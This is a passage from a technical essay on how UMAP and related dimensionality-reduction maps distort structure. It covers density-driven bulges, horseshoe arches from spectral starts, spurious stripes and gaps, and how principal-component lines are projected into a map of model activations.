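Suppose one half of the rectangle is four times as dense, so that it holds 12,000 points and the other half holds 3,000. The neighbour radius in the dense half falls from 0.069 to 0.035. The sparse half is still about 43 steps long and 14 wide, but the dense half is now 87 long and 29 wide, so UMAP should draw it about twice as long and twice as wide as the other half. The map then has a body with a large head, although the outline of the data is still the same rectangle.

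In a map of model internals, the density of points depends partly on what the researcher chose to sample. Wang and colleagues drew 20,000 tokens from each of thirteen text collections. If someone drew four times as many from the collection of computer code, the regions containing code tokens would be denser, and part of the body might swell even though the network hadn't changed. A bulge is therefore worth checking against the local density before interpreting it as an organ of the model.

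*Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs* also shows that such an effect can heavily distort a layout from Isomap, an older method that places points so that the distances between them match the path lengths through the graph. The distortion arises when every link counts equally, because the shortest paths then make large detours around dense regions. UMAP does not match path lengths, so its distortion need not be as strong.

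Density affects the steps less as the number of dimensions grows. Quadrupling the density shortens them by a factor of 4^(1/d), which is 2 in two dimensions, 1.32 in five and 1.09 in sixteen. Here d is the number of directions in which the points actually spread at the scale of a neighbourhood, which may be well below the number of columns.

Step counts also become less informative as the number of dimensions rises. If n points fill a ball in d dimensions evenly, crossing the ball takes about 2·(n/k)^(1/d) steps, ignoring effects at the surface. With 260,000 points and k = 45, that is 152 steps in two dimensions, 11 in five and fewer than 4 in fifteen. With so few steps from one side to the other, the graph has hardly any interior, and its neighbourhoods will not fit in a plane.

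In such data, the number of points in a region may matter more than the number of steps across it. Wang and colleagues mention that UMAP tends to show data as roughly uniformly dense. If so, a region with four times as many points takes up about four times the area, whatever its dimension. Counting steps gives the same result for flat data, where doubling both length and width quadruples the area. The two rules give different results for high-dimensional data, and no theorem establishes which is more accurate.

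### Why a straight body bends

The rectangle is straight, but its map may curve like an arch or twist partway along. The cause lies in the starting layout, which uses the lowest eigenvectors of the neighbour graph. For a large, even sample these approximate the natural wave patterns of the rectangle. If x runs from 0 to 6 along the long side and y from 0 to 1 along the short side, the patterns are

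cos(mπx/6) · cos(nπy)

for whole numbers m and n, with eigenvalues proportional to m²/36 + n².

Apart from the constant pattern (m = n = 0), the patterns with the lowest eigenvalues have n = 0 and m = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. In these units, their eigenvalues are 0.03, 0.11, 0.25, 0.44 and 0.69. The first pattern that varies along the short side (m = 0, n = 1) has an eigenvalue of 1, the same as the sixth pattern along the long side.

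A two-dimensional starting layout uses only the lowest two, u = cos(πx/6) and v = cos(2πx/6). Neither depends on y, so all points at the same position along the length start on the same spot. And because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the two coordinates satisfy

v = 2u² − 1

which is a parabola. The two ends of the rectangle start at (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and its middle starts at (0, −1). Adding a third dimension does not help, because the third eigenvector runs along the long side too.

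Chen and Meilă (2019) show in *Selecting the independent coordinates of manifolds with large aspect ratios* that, for a strip of length W and width H, the width first appears in the eigenvector whose rank is W/H, rounded up. A two-dimensional layout built from the first two eigenvectors therefore loses the width whenever the strip is more than twice as long as it is wide.

*Manifold Learning* (Goldberg, Zakai and colleagues, 2008) explains why this happens to a whole family of methods. These methods look for coordinates that change as little as possible between neighbours, but they require every coordinate to have the same variance. To give the short side that variance, a method has to stretch it a lot, which pulls neighbours apart. A second wave along the long side reaches the same variance with less change between neighbours. In the 6 by 1 rectangle, the eigenvalue, which measures this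 change, is 0.11 for the second lengthwise wave, a ninth of its value for a wave across the width.

Goldberg and colleagues applied a related method, local tangent space alignment, to a strip of the same proportions. On clean data, it produced a filled, roughly square shape. When they added noise at right angles to the strip, with a standard deviation of only 0.01, the output collapsed to something close to a curve. Vectors from a neural network are never as clean as points on a flat strip, so any map that starts from such a method could collapse in the same way.

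Statisticians call the resulting arch the horseshoe effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes studied it in the 2005 votes of the US House of Representatives (*Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, 2008). They measured how often each pair of 401 members disagreed over 669 roll calls, then rescaled the results so that large disagreements counted for less. Multidimensional scaling produced two horseshoes, one for each party.

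To explain the shape, they analysed members spaced evenly along a single line from left to right, with the same rescaling. The first two coordinates are then approximately

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

where x is a member's position between 0 and 1. Plotted against each other, these give a horseshoe. The curve is not quite a parabola, because the sine passes its peak just before each end and the tips curl inwards. The members in this model differ in only one respect, their place in the order. The curvature comes entirely from the method, which has accurate distances only for members who are close together. The review *Manifold learning* (2023) accordingly treats a horseshoe as a possible sign that one dimension of the data has collapsed.

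UMAP adds a little random noise to the starting layout, which separates points that lie on the same spot. Attraction and repulsion between points can then widen the layout again. Kohli, Cloninger and Mishne (2021), in *LDLE*, tested this on a rectangle sixteen times as long as it was wide. The eigenvectors alone gave a parabola. UMAP largely recovered the strip, although its maps occasionally have twists and sharp turns that the data lack.

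UMAP can take many passes to repair a poor starting layout. Chen and Meilă ran it for 500 passes on a strip about 6.3 times as long as it was wide. When they started from the lowest eigenvectors, the strip crossed itself in some maps and broke into separate pieces in others. Random starts also broke it up. The maps were much cleaner when they started from the first and seventh eigenvectors, which cover the strip's length and width. UMAP needed three to five times as many passes to fix the crossings and breaks when it started from the usual layout.

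Optimization is much less able to find the overall course of a body from a random start. *ActUp* (2023) tested this on the Swiss roll, a flat strip rolled into a spiral, and neither UMAP nor t-SNE unrolled it. This fits Yang's analysis, in which the large-scale arrangement of the starting layout mostly survives, though additional passes move the map further away from it. Repulsion between distant parts of a map is also very weak, so little force straightens an arch once each stretch of it has settled.

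A bend, knot or break in a long body is therefore poor evidence of the same structure in the data, especially if it disappears when the analyst changes the initialization or runs the optimization longer.

### Where the stripes come from

UMAP computes the map without using the labels, which the analyst adds afterwards as colours. Stripes appear if points with the same label have similar positions along some direction in the original space. In the rectangle, a point's neighbours all lie within about 0.07 of it, just over 1% of the length, so the mix of labels around a point in the map is close to the mix around it in the data. The stripes run across the body if the labels vary along the long direction, and lengthwise if they vary along a shorter one.

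This does not require separate groups. Suppose the positions along PC1 follow a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each point is red if its position plus some random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.6, is above zero, and blue if it is below. Then 50% of the points at the centre are red, rising to 80% at half a standard deviation to the right and 95% at one standard deviation. The map of this cloud would have a red end and a blue end, although the cloud is one continuous Gaussian. Plotting can make the colours look even purer because later dots cover earlier ones, so a region that is 70% red may look solid red.

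This kind of stripe is a gradient, in which the label becomes gradually more or less common along a single population. A mixture of two overlapping populations with different centres can produce a similar stripe. For example, if two equally large groups have centres two within-group standard deviations apart, their combined distribution has one broad peak with no dip in the middle. When that distribution is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the share of red points at each position is within about one percentage point of the share in the gradient example.

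The colours therefore cannot distinguish these two cases. The density is about 14% lower at the centre of the mixture than at the centre of the single bell curve. But UMAP tends to even out density, so a histogram of the PC1 scores is a better place to look for the difference.

When the centres are far enough apart, the density dips between them. At a separation of four standard deviations, the density halfway between the groups is 27% of the density at the peaks. In a flat cloud the steps there are nearly twice as long, so by the step argument the waist should be about half as wide as the rest of the body. The body stays in one piece because there are enough points in the middle to link the two sides.

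The third possibility is a true gap, a stretch with no points, which can split a map even when it is very narrow. Suppose we remove all the points from a band 0.15 units wide across the middle of the rectangle, 2.5% of its length. A point at the edge of the band now has neighbours on one side only, and at k = 15 they all lie within about 0.10 units. Almost no links cross the band, so UMAP may draw two islands. At k = 45 the neighbourhood extends to about 0.17 units, and some links do cross. The gap would barely change the PCA result.

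UMAP can also draw a gap where the data has none. In *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (2023), UMAP with k = 15 left a gap in its drawing of a connected loop with little noise. The paper suggests this may be partly because UMAP tends to break continuous shapes into fragments. Before treating two bands as separate groups, an analyst should check whether any points lie between them in the original space.

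The stripes in Wang and colleagues' map have more than one origin. Along PC2, tokens that complete a word pair seen earlier in the text lie towards one side, but their scores overlap with those of other tokens, so there is no clean gap in that direction. Among the principal components, the streak of numbers appears only in PC5, so a visible stripe may come from a direction with very little variance.

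Wang and colleagues suggest that the bands arise because different, possibly overlapping, sets of attention heads handle different kinds of token. That may be right, but the bands alone do not establish it. In their data, position along PC1 follows the average response across all heads, so two kinds of token could form separate bands along PC1 because every head responds more strongly to one kind than to the other.

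### Long bodies without a dominant component

A long body does not imply a dominant component. It means that the neighbour links form a long chain, and a chain can wind through many dimensions. The simplest example is the ring of Damrich and Hamprecht. Points spaced evenly around a ring have the same variance in every direction of its plane, so PC1 and PC2 explain 50% each.

The voting model of Diaconis and colleagues is a less obvious example. Each bill has a cut-point on the line from left to right, and members on opposite sides of it vote differently. If the cut-points are spread evenly, two members at positions x and y disagree on a share |x − y| of the bills. So a member's nearest neighbours are the members next to them in the order, and UMAP should draw the House as a thread.

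PCA of the same votes looks quite different. With many members and many bills, the scores on successive components are proportional to cos(πx), cos(2πx), cos(3πx) and so on, and their variances are in the ratio 1 : 1/4 : 1/9 and so on. These terms sum to π²/6, so PC1 explains 6/π², or 61%, of the variance and PC2 explains 15%. Almost two-fifths of the variance lies outside PC1, even though a single ordering accounts for every difference between the members. Plotting the first two scores against each other gives a parabola, as with the rectangle.

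The share can be much lower still. Suppose each point has the sixteen coordinates cos θ, cos 2θ, …, cos 16θ, with θ spaced evenly from 0 to π. The coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so every principal component explains 6.25% of the variance. The points still lie on a single path that never crosses itself, because the first coordinate falls steadily from 1 to −1. With 6,000 points and k = 15, each point's nearest neighbours are those just before and after it on the path, so a successful UMAP layout would be one long thread.

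## Experiments on data whose structure is known or can be measured

An actual run of UMAP may produce something far from that one long thread. Researchers study how it goes wrong by running it on data they built themselves, such as points on a circle, or on real data whose structure they can measure in the original space.

### Repeated runs and noise

UMAP uses random numbers, so two runs on the same table can give different maps. An obvious check on a surprising shape is to rerun UMAP with a new random seed and see whether the shape comes back. To examine what such repeats can reveal, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026, *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*) ran UMAP on 31 datasets at its default settings (k = 15, min_dist = 0.1). They made 1,000 maps of each dataset with fewer than 100,000 points, and 100 or 10 maps of each larger one. They compared each map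 with the first by Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after one map has been shifted, rotated and rescaled to fit the other as closely as possible.

UMAP gave nearly the same map on every run for some datasets but not for others. For a dataset of circles in three dimensions, the number of apparent clusters and outliers changed from run to run, even with the same settings.

Stable patterns that aren't in the data are more worrying. Nylund and colleagues also mapped points from a single three-dimensional Gaussian, a round cloud with no clusters. The map had patches of higher and lower density that the Gaussian lacks, and these patches hardly moved across 1,000 aligned maps, whose median was almost identical to a single map.

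This makes sense because every run starts from the same points, and so has practically the same neighbour graph and the same spectral starting layout. Any finite sample is lumpy by chance. Even in a smooth cloud, a density estimate from a point's 15 nearest neighbours is typically off by about 26% (1/√15). Those lumps are in the graph, so they appear in every run's plot.

Rerunning UMAP therefore tests only the random part of the layout stage. A shape that vanishes under a new seed came from the layout, but one that stays may come from the network, from chance in the sample, or from a systematic bias of the algorithm like the one that thinned Damrich and Hamprecht's ring.

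A stronger check is to change the data before each run. Nylund and colleagues added random noise to the points or left some out, then took the median of each point's positions across runs. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the spurious patches with little effect on standard quality scores. Higher levels damaged local neighbourhoods but generally improved several scores for clusters and overall arrangement.

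Researchers studying model internals often have a better option, because they can easily get more inputs. They can collect a second set of tokens and map it separately, and lumps that arose by chance will then fall in different places. Larger neighbourhoods also help, which is one merit of the sweep by Wang and colleagues, who raised n_neighbors from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000.

### The starting layout

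In 2019 Becht and colleagues argued that UMAP preserves the overall arrangement of data better than t-SNE and reproduces it more consistently. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, noticed that the UMAP runs had started from a spectral layout and the t-SNE runs from random positions, so the comparison had mixed the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the starting layout.

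The simplest test used 7,000 points on a circle, with noise equal to a thousandth of the radius. At k = 15, each point links to roughly seven others on either side, so a full circuit takes about 1,000 links. UMAP recovered the circle when it started from the spectral layout, but produced a tangle with several tears when it started from random positions.

They then repeated the original comparison on three datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells, running both algorithms with both kinds of start. They measured the correlation between distances in the original space and distances in the map. They also measured reproducibility, the correlation between cells' positions in a map of 200,000 randomly chosen cells and their positions in the map of the full dataset. The table gives both measures for each dataset.

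| Measure and dataset | UMAP, spectral start | UMAP, random start | t-SNE, PCA start | t-SNE, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of distances, first dataset | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Correlation of distances, second dataset | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Correlation of distances, third dataset | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Reproducibility, first dataset | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
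| Reproducibility, second dataset | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Reproducibility, third dataset | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

For both measures, the start mattered more than the algorithm. A map can also be reproducible without being accurate, because similar starts lead to similar maps. On the third dataset in the table, t-SNE with a PCA start reproduced its arrangement with a correlation of 0.92, but its distances had a correlation of only 0.28 with the real distances.

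An informed start can impose structure on the map. If an analyst starts UMAP from the first two principal components and then finds that the body runs along PC1, the agreement comes partly from the start. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, argue that a random start is more likely to impose structure, because the arrangement of clusters then often depends on the seed. That is a good reason to avoid random starts.

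### Connected data drawn in pieces

In *EmbedOR*, Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025) tested UMAP and several other methods on noisy samples from shapes they chose, including circles, tori (ring-shaped surfaces), a branching tree and the Swiss roll. At default settings, UMAP broke up continuous parts of every dataset.

Others have found the same thing with other shapes. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization*, used t-SNE and UMAP to flatten a three-dimensional model of a mammoth, and both split connected parts of the animal into false clusters. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, got separate islands from a Swiss roll at some values of n_neighbors, and no value recovered the original sheet.

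Saidi and colleagues measured the distortion by comparing distances in the map with geodesic distances, the lengths of the shortest routes that stay within the noise-free shape. Over ten trials, the average rank correlation for UMAP was 0.48 on the circles, 0.68 on the tori, 0.84 on the Swiss roll and 0.92 on the tree. These figures are on the high side because they come from the best settings in a wide search that relied on knowing the true shape.

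Part of the problem is in the graph, because noise moves some points towards a part of the shape where they do not belong and they become linked to it. An earlier method by the same group removes these shortcuts before the layout begins. It uses Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which gives each link a value between −2 and 1. The value is 1 when the two ends have the same neighbours, and −2 when they have no neighbours in common and no links join one end's neighbours to the other's.

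After this pruning, UMAP at default settings scored 0.91 on the circles and 0.98 on the Swiss roll. Much of the error on the circles therefore came from the graph, and a better layout could not have fixed it. But pruning lowered the score on the tree from 0.92 to 0.70, and some breaks remained.

The paper's method, EmbedOR, keeps the suspicious links but treats them as longer. In the noisy circles, an average of 140 links joined points on different circles. A random third of all links would have contained about 47 of these, but the third that were shortest by EmbedOR's measure contained only 2. The measure needs no labels, so an analyst could use it on a table of model internals.

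Saidi and colleagues also drew these short links over UMAP maps of real data. On the handwritten digits, some links crossed the wide gaps that UMAP had put between 4s and 1s and between 7s and 1s. Such a link is a sign that the gap may be false. But EmbedOR's better overall scores on real data are weaker evidence than its scores on the synthetic shapes, because the true structure of the real data was unknown and the comparison instead used the same distance that EmbedOR is designed to preserve.

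Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) trace false gaps to discontinuities in the map. They consider where one added point would land if all the others stayed fixed, which assigns every position in the original space a position in the map. At some places in the original space, a tiny movement makes the map position jump. One kind of jump exaggerates the separation between clusters, and another creates spurious local structure.

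Points added to a finished map can also show a structure they lack in the original space. Chari and Pachter fitted UMAP to a table of cells, then used its transform step to add new points that were spread uniformly through the original space. On the map, the new points formed a structure much like that of the cells.

### Graph error and layout error

When a group appears in two pieces, the graph may already have separated it, or the layout may have torn it apart. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, tell these cases apart by scoring the graph before UMAP draws it. Their method needs a label for each point. For a point i, they define

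precision = (weight of i's links to points with its label) / (weight of all i's links)

recall = T / (T + M)

Here T is the number of points with i's label that are directly linked to i, and M is the number of points with that label that no chain of same-label links connects to i. A stricter version of recall also counts same-label points with no direct link to i as missing. Low precision means the graph mixes the group with others, and low recall means it has broken the group up.

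They first tried the scores with t-SNE on three well-separated clusters of 50 points in a plane. At a perplexity of 2, precision was perfect but recall was very low, and the plot showed many small clumps. At 5, both scores were perfect. By 149, precision had fallen to 0.37, barely above the 0.33 that a point would get if it were linked equally to all the others.

The fibre-tract example applies the method to a real dataset of 19,029 streamlines, which are traced paths of nerve fibres in the brain. Each streamline is a vector of 40 numbers and belongs to one of eight labelled bundles. Van der Hoorn and colleagues ran UMAP twice at its default settings.

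In one map, the lilac bundle cuts the pink bundle in two. This split is a layout error, not evidence of two kinds of pink fibre. Recall for the pink points is very high, so they form a single connected piece in the graph, and the pink bundle is whole in a second map made with the same settings. The closeness of the two bundles does come from the graph, because some pink points link to lilac points, which lowers their precision.

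The blue bundle also appears in several pieces, but its recall is close to 0. The graph has few links between the pieces, and a new seed will not bring them together, though a larger neighbourhood might. In a search over t-SNE perplexities, this bundle held together completely at about 1,331, compared with a common default of 30. Raising the perplexity that far moved several other bundles closer together, so no single setting suited them all.

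Low and high recall values can both mislead. Suppose 100 points have broken away from a bundle of 5,000. A point in the main part with 20 same-label links has a recall of 20/(20 + 100) = 0.17, although 98% of the bundle is in one piece. Conversely, a single link between two large halves gives every point a recall of 1. An analyst should therefore also count the links that cross a split before calling it an artefact.

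The scores are also computed as if the labels were the true groups. A dataset of human activities had six labelled classes, but its graph suggested about three groups. Precision rose considerably when van der Hoorn and colleagues replaced the labels with three clusters computed in the original space. Token categories chosen by a researcher could fail to match a network's groupings in the same way.

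### The elephant and the reply

The most thorough argument about what these maps preserve comes from single-cell biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. A UMAP or t-SNE map coloured by cell type is a standard figure in the field.

Chari and Pachter compared such maps with the original measurements. For each cell, they listed its 30 nearest neighbours in the original space and its 30 nearest in the map. The average Jaccard distance between the lists was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 neighbours in common. They also ranked the cell types by their distance from one another in the original space and in the map. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.4 or lower.

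One dataset of mouse embryos contained about 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells in which all the cells were equally far from one another. The distances were small in some groups and large in others, but the map scattered both kinds in the same way.

Chari and Pachter merged two sets of pancreas cells by two methods. Both methods mixed the cells to a similar degree in the original space, but in the UMAP maps one merger looked well mixed and the other did not. Someone who compares the maps of two neural networks, or of one network at two stages of training, could be misled in the same way.

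Chari and Pachter also argue from theory that 10,000 cells would need at least 1,842 dimensions to keep every distance within 20% of its original value. "At least" is too strong, because the figure matches 8·ln(n)/ε², which gives enough dimensions for any dataset of n points. A particular dataset may need far fewer, and points that already lie in a plane need only two.

Chari and Pachter trained a network called Picasso to place cells inside any outline they chose while preserving the distances between cells as well as it could. Their best-known example uses the outline of an elephant. On three datasets, they measured how well each map preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant preserved the distances between types about as well as UMAP and t-SNE did, and it preserved the spread within types better. They concluded that the shapes in such maps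 are arbitrary.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores and disputed what they mean. Both measures concern distances, which UMAP and t-SNE do not try to preserve. They added four measures of neighbourhoods and groups:

- Nearest-neighbour accuracy is how well a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the map predict its type. It was above 90% for UMAP and t-SNE on every dataset, and below 62% for the elephant and for PCA in two dimensions.
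- Nearest-neighbour recall is the share of a cell's ten original neighbours that are still among its ten nearest in the map. It was above 15% for UMAP and t-SNE and below 5% for the other two.
- The silhouette score was more than 0.3 higher for UMAP and t-SNE.
- The agreement between cell types and clusters found in the map (adjusted mutual information) was more than 0.25 higher.

The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Lause and colleagues also found that most of a cell's nearest neighbours in the map are wrong, since recall stayed below 40% for every method. But random placement of 10,000 cells would give a recall of about 0.1%, so the wrong neighbours are mostly still close to the cell in the original data. Both sides accept that the maps distort distances and advise against using map coordinates for further calculations.

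Chari and Pachter found that two-dimensional maps predicted cell types consistently worse than the original data did, while Lause and colleagues found that UMAP and t-SNE maps predicted them as well or better. The datasets overlap only in part, and Chari and Pachter used 50 neighbours instead of ten, which may account for the difference.

They disagree mainly about using the maps for exploration. Chari and Pachter call the maps counter-productive for this and would treat them as cartoons to draw after the analysis. Lause and colleagues recommend using them to suggest hypotheses, such as that an outlying cluster exists, which researchers then have to confirm in the original data.

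Lause and colleagues are right on the narrow question of the elephant. A map that keeps cell types apart is more informative than one that mixes them, even if the two score equally on preserving distances. The cell-type labels came from clustering the same data, which weakens their case, so they also simulated a dataset with known classes. UMAP and t-SNE again separated the classes, while the elephant and PCA did not.

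That simulation shows that UMAP can find real groups, but it does not test whether UMAP also draws false ones, which is the error in the mammoth and the Swiss roll. A high silhouette score in the map does not prove that the groups are real, since Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can draw sharp clusters from data with hardly any separation.

The reply also offers no support for the outline of a map, because moving the islands around without overlap would barely change nearest-neighbour accuracy or recall. So these results give some reason to trust that tokens on one island belong together, but none to trust the length or the bend of a body.

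### How often published work misreads maps

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 visual analysis papers that used dimensionality reduction, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Based on earlier experiments and user studies, they judged both methods suitable for finding clusters, outliers and a point's neighbours. They recommended PCA or multidimensional scaling instead for judging distances between points or clusters, the separation of labelled classes, or the density of clusters.

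By this standard, UMAP had the highest ratio of misuse to use among the four common methods. PCA and multidimensional scaling were misused too, in around half of the papers that used them. Of the papers, 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. One explanation from Jeon and colleagues' interviews is that some researchers regard t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism".

These counts measure how often the method didn't suit the task. They don't measure how many published conclusions are false, because an analyst can read a distance from a UMAP map and happen to be right. The list of suitable tasks is also disputable, because it includes finding outliers, and UMAP tended to place outliers inside clusters in experiments by Bergam and colleagues.

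*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a review of biology, chemistry, physics and business, found that researchers in these fields use PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. They also use projections to explore data and to confirm what they already believe, in ways that may lead to spurious interpretations.

Misreading a UMAP plot can matter outside the laboratory. Nylund and colleagues describe how critics objected to a plot from a project to sequence the genomes of a million people in the United States. The plot, coloured by self-reported race, had sharply defined clusters, which critics said falsely implied that race is biologically determined.

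### From test data to a real table

UMAP has split a connected mammoth, so an island in a map does not by itself prove that the data has a gap. But we can't estimate from this one example how likely a particular island in a map of token vectors is to be false. That likelihood depends on the number of points, the noise, the dimension of the data and k.

Results from one circle may not even hold for another. In Kobak and Linderman's example, the noise was very small, and going once around the circle took about 1,000 links. If the noise were a tenth of the radius, the same 7,000 points would form a broad band, and going around would take only about 150 links. A random start would probably distort the plot less in that case. Vectors from a language model differ from both circles in many more ways.

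Test data are more informative when they resemble the table being studied. An analyst could generate artificial tables with the same number of rows and the same covariance as the real one, but no separate groups, and map them with the same settings. If 30 out of 100 such maps contained an island, an island in the real map would be weak evidence of a group. If none did, the rate of false islands for data of this kind would probably be below 3%. The analyst could also add a small group to the artificial tables and see how often it appears in the maps, which would show whether the absence of an island is evidence that the real table has no such group.

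The answer would still hold only for data of that kind. For example, an artificial Gaussian cloud with the right covariance lacks the uneven density of a real sample of tokens, so an experiment on it cannot rule out uneven density as the cause of a bulge.

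## How principal-component lines are drawn in a map, and what they can show

An analyst can also add artificial points to the map of a real table, which is how Wang and colleagues drew their black principal-component lines. Such a line is the closest thing a UMAP map has to a labelled axis, because the analyst knows exactly where each of its points lies in the original space.

### The procedure

1. Standardize the columns of the table, and keep the means and standard deviations.
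2. Run PCA on the standardized table. Each component is a vector v of length 1.
3. Fit UMAP to the same standardized table and save the fitted model.
4. Choose evenly spaced values of t, such as −12, −11.9, …, 12, and compute the points mean + t·v. (The mean of a standardized table is zero.)
5. Pass these points through transform, the UMAP step that places new points in a finished map without moving the old ones.
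6. Join the resulting positions in order of t, and mark the positive end.

The point at t = 3 has a score of 3 on the chosen component and 0 on every other, which is very rare for a real row. In Wang and colleagues' table, the components after PC1 hold 4.81% of a total variance of 16, so a typical token lies about √0.77 ≈ 0.88 units from the PC1 line. The standard deviation along the line is much larger, at 3.9.

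PCA and UMAP have to use the same scaling. If the analyst computes the line in the original units, they have to standardize its points with the real table's means and standard deviations before passing them to `transform`. Standardizing the points with their own means and standard deviations would ruin the line, because column j holds the values t·vⱼ, and dividing these by their standard deviation removes the size of vⱼ and leaves only its sign. Two components whose entries have the same signs would then produce the same line.

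### How transform places a point

The umap-learn package and uwot, a version of UMAP for R, place new points in much the same way. The short uwot guide *embedding new data* lists the steps, and McInnes's *Source code for umap.umap_* contains the exact arithmetic.

For each new point, UMAP's transform method finds the k nearest neighbours among the original points. It does not link new points to each other, even when they are adjacent on a line, so the algorithm does not ensure that the line stays connected in the map.

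At its default settings, umap-learn sets the offset ρ to zero for new points, so the link to a neighbour at distance d gets the weight exp(−d/σ). uwot's guide suggests that this is because new points already start near their neighbours and do not need a full-strength link to hold them there.

The scale σ still adapts to each point. The weights must again sum to log₂(k), or 3.91 for k = 15, but the sum leaves out the nearest neighbour. If a point is so remote that all fifteen neighbours are at almost the same distance, each gets a weight of about 3.91/14 = 0.28. The weight is the same at a distance of ten units or ten thousand, because σ grows in proportion to the distance. The weights therefore don't reflect how remote a new point is. The same is true of outliers in the fitted table, though their weights are calculated slightly differently.

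The new point starts at the weighted average of its neighbours' positions in the map. For a remote point, the weights are nearly equal, so this is close to a plain average. The average always lies within the region the neighbours span, so no line can start outside that region.

The last step is a short optimization in which links pull the new point towards its neighbours and randomly chosen original points push it away. Only the new point moves; *Add New Points to an Existing Embedding*, the uwot source code, states that the original coordinates "will NOT update during the optimization". Both umap-learn and uwot start with steps a quarter of the usual size. By default, umap-learn makes 100 passes for up to 10,000 new points and 30 for more, while uwot makes a third as many as it used for the original map, according to the R Project's reference page. The balance of forces worked out earlier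 for outliers also applies here, so a remote point should end up no more than about two map units from its neighbours.

An analyst could instead add the invented points to the table and run UMAP again, but the result could be very different because the points would then count as one another's neighbours. Wherever the line ran through empty space, they would form a chain of their own, which UMAP would probably draw as a thread sticking out of the body. A report should therefore name the method used. Wang and colleagues describe "recomputing UMAP" on the extrapolated points after fitting the data, which is consistent with using transform, but they do not name it.

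The software version also matters. According to a warning in McInnes's code, a future release of umap-learn will by default use a different starting layout and optimizer, which will produce different maps.

### New points like the old ones, and new points unlike them

UMAP's transform method works well when the new points resemble the data used to fit the map. The tutorial *Transforming New Data with UMAP* fits a map to three-quarters of a small set of handwritten digits and then adds the remaining quarter. A classifier that labels each added digit by its nearest neighbours in the map is right 98.4% of the time, the same as when it uses the original pixels.

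A companion page, UMAP's guide *Transforming New Data with Parametric UMAP*, adds points of a new kind to a fitted map. It fits the map to 26,995 digits that include no 2s, then adds 30,000 digits, about 3,000 of them 2s. The other digits land in the right places, but many of the 2s land on top of other digits, and some are scattered between the clusters.

The guide then repeats the test with parametric UMAP, which trains a neural network to place the points. The 2s again land badly at first, but after further training on data that includes them, they form their own clear cluster. So a UMAP method can separate the 2s, and they landed on other digits because the finished map had no place for them. A finished map also has no place for the points on a principal-component line that lie beyond the data.

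### A line that leaves the data

Take 10,000 points from a Gaussian cloud in a plane, with a standard deviation of 6 along one axis and 1 along the other. The two variances have the same ratio as those of the earlier rectangle, 36 to 1. (The coordinates stand for scores in a table that is already standardized. Standardizing them again would make the cloud round.)

Suppose an analyst draws both lines from −12 to 12. On the long axis, this is two standard deviations each way, and about 95% of the points have scores in that range. On the short axis, it is twelve standard deviations each way. The largest of 10,000 draws from a standard bell curve is usually about 3.9, so the short line extends about 8 units past the data at each end.

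The table covers one arm of the short line with k = 15. The figures are averages calculated from the Gaussian formula, so a particular sample will differ a little.

| Position on the line | Distance to the 15th neighbour | Average position of the 15 neighbours along the short axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 9.4 | 3.0 |

Up to about 2 units out, the neighbours advance about as far as the line does. Between 4 and 12 units, the line advances by 8 units but its neighbours advance by only 0.3, and the points at 6 and 12 share about 11 of their 15 neighbours. UMAP's transform therefore puts the outer two-thirds of the arm in nearly the same place, at the edge of the body. If the arm has 120 evenly spaced points, about 80 of them land there.

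The weights do not help separate these points. At position 12, the nearest neighbour has a weight of about 0.30 and the fifteenth about 0.27.

In the finished map, the short line crosses the body and stops at its edges. It would look almost the same if it were drawn to ±5 instead of ±12, so its length doesn't show how far the data extend along PC2 or how important PC2 is.

The distance from a remote point on the line to a row x is close to t − v·x, so the point's nearest neighbours are the rows with the highest scores on v. If the line extends far enough, its end therefore starts at the average map position of the k = 15 highest-scoring rows. If those rows lie together, the end of the line marks where they are, which an analyst could also see by colouring them. If they are scattered over the map, their average may fall where none of them is.

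### What a line can show

Within the data, a line shows which way a component runs through the body. An analyst needs to know this before calling part of a map the "PC1 end". The line also shows whether the map preserves the order along the component. The order is preserved on that path if the positions for t = −12, −11, …, 12 follow one another along the body without doubling back.

A line can also help explain why a body of points in the map is arched. The invented points lie on a straight line in the original space. If they stay close to the data and their image follows the arch from end to end, the data along that path are straight and the map has bent them. If the data curve in the original space, the straight line moves away from them, and its image cuts across the arch or jumps.

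A ring is an extreme case. If the data lie on a circle around the mean, every point on the positive half of a line through the centre is nearest to the same spot on the circle, and every point on the negative half is nearest to the opposite spot. The line therefore appears in the map as two piles of points with a jump between them, although the circle has no gap. The line also stays within the range of the data in every column, so checking the range would not reveal the problem.

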